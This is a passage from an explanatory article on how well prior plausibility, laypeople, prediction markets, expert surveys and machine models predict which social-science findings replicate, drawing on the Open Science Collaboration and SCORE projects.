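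A modest difference in priors could produce that gap. Suppose that 20% of the less surprising hypotheses are true and 5% of the more surprising ones, and that the original studies and the replications all have power of 0.6. Then 75% of the significant findings on less surprising hypotheses would be true, compared with 39% of those on more surprising ones. The replication rates would be about 46% and 25%.

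The evidence is weaker than that match suggests. With 97 studies, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.42 and −0.05. The Open Science Collaboration also calculated 65 correlations between features of the studies and measures of success, so a few would look strong by chance. But Bayes' rule predicts this correlation, which makes it easier to believe than an unexpected pattern from the same search.

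Social psychology had smaller effects and a lower replication rate than cognitive psychology. If its findings were also more surprising, part of the correlation between surprise and replication failure would reflect statistical power. Surprise was also only weakly correlated (0.10) with the drop in effect size.

The original p-value had a correlation of −0.33 with replication, making it a slightly better predictor than surprise. Original studies with a p-value below 0.02 replicated 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those above 0.04. The perceived importance of a finding and the expertise of the original team were only weakly correlated with replication (−0.11 and −0.07).

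Wilson and Wixted think famous findings are less reliable than others. Their model gives ordinary hypotheses a 50% chance of being true, but they don't apply that figure to implausible claims such as precognition. They argue that implausible results attract attention when they reach statistical significance, because they then seem to have scientific approval, and so they are overrepresented among influential findings. If they are right, people who mostly read about research in the news see less reliable findings than people who read every article in a journal.

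### Predictions by laypeople and experts

If implausible claims fail more often, people should be able to predict some failures without repeating the experiment. One study asked laypeople whether 27 published social science findings would replicate. When they read only a short description of each finding, they were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When they also saw how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67% of the time.

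The laypeople's predictions were also most useful when they largely agreed. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, a post by the researchers on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports that all four studies most people expected to fail did fail. The laypeople were divided about 13 others, of which five replicated. Four studies are a small sample, however.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, recruited researchers to forecast replications of 28 classic studies in social psychology and decision making. In a survey, participants first estimated the studies' chances of replicating. Each then received $50 to trade contracts on the results. The market and the survey average each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%). Sixteen of the studies replicated, so always predicting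 success would have been right 57% of the time.

Earlier prediction markets did somewhat better. A 2021 analysis by Gordon and others, cited by Chandrashekar and colleagues, pooled several forecasting projects and found that markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%. In the same analysis, 74% of the original findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the significant findings with higher p-values. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time, about as often as the markets.

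Market prices still contain more information than the rule, because a price can distinguish a claim that is 55% likely to replicate from one that is 90% likely. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the rule. Experts can also read the p-values before they trade, so their success comes partly from reading the evidence well and not only from their priors.

SCORE's organisers collected forecasts on a much larger scale, using two approaches that Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. One, Replication Markets, combined trading with surveys that rewarded accuracy. The other, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim in a structured way and then combined their estimates mathematically. Together the projects covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues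 could check the forecasts against only 37 high-powered replications.

The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, which means they ranked a claim that replicated above one that didn't about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 37 replications, luck could move the accuracy figures by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

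Other comparisons within SCORE were less encouraging. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that human and machine predictions had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication outcomes, with individual correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. If half of all claims replicate, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 59% of the claims a forecaster rates above average will replicate, compared with about 41% of the others.

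### Predictions by machines

Computer programs could assess far more papers than people can, and SCORE funded three teams to build programs to do this. Their methods included analysing the structure of a paper's argument and running markets in which software agents trade with each other. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems reproduced the pattern of human judgements moderately well but could not tell which claims were replicable. This may be partly because the teams designed the systems to predict experts' judgements.

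In 2025 the nonprofit Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, started a public contest in which teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate. The contest used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't. The baseline was 0.25, the score for giving every claim a 50% chance. This baseline is fair because about half of the claims replicated, so knowing the overall rate would hardly improve the score.

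| Round | Claims | Teams that beat the baseline | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | About 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 (August 2026) | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

For each team's best model, *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, and median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. In the second round, teams could train their models on the first round's outcomes, which probably helped.

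In *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Round 3 Results* (2026), Tyner attributes most of the decline in the third round to poorer calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched the actual replication rates less closely. When a model was very confident that a claim would replicate, the claim failed much more often than the forecast implied. The best-rated fifth of claims still replicated about twice as often as the worst-rated fifth. But with 41 claims in total, each fifth contains only about eight, so a few outcomes could change that comparison considerably.

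The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. As of the third round, the evidence is that programs can learn something about which claims will fail, but their performance varies too much for one program's probability to replace a replication.

### How much the reader's prior is worth

The laypeople who read only descriptions come closest to a test of plausibility without evidence. Their accuracy of 59% means that a judgement of "this will replicate" multiplies the odds of replication by about 1.4, and "this won't" divides them by the same amount. The surprise ratings in the 2015 project give a factor of about 1.5, which moves even odds to about 60% for an ordinary-sounding claim and about 40% for a surprising one. Forecasters who are right 73% of the time give a factor of 2.7, but they have usually seen the statistics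 as well.

These factors apply to the probability that a claim replicates, and they probably understate how well people can judge whether it is true. In Wilson and Wixted's model, a person who knew which original findings were true would predict only 66% of the replication outcomes correctly, because 37% of the replications of real effects fail. Always predicting success would be right 58% of the time. If replications detected 80% of real effects and 60% of findings were true, perfect knowledge would allow 87% accuracy. An accuracy of 60% to 70% is therefore close to the limit when replications have low power, but some way below it when they have high power.

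The claims in these projects were also fairly similar in plausibility. Most came from established social science journals, where editors and reviewers had already found them credible enough to publish. Failures would presumably be easier to predict in a group of claims that ranged from the effect of practice on memory to precognition. The factor of 1.5 is a guide to how far a reader should mark down a mildly surprising psychology paper, but it doesn't limit how much to doubt a claim that contradicts well-tested physics.

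Forecasters also tend to expect too many successes. In the pooled analysis by Gordon and others, markets overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12. For the 28 classic studies, market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. These participants were too optimistic even though they knew that replications often fail and could earn money by being right, so a reader who has just found a paper convincing should probably be less confident in it.
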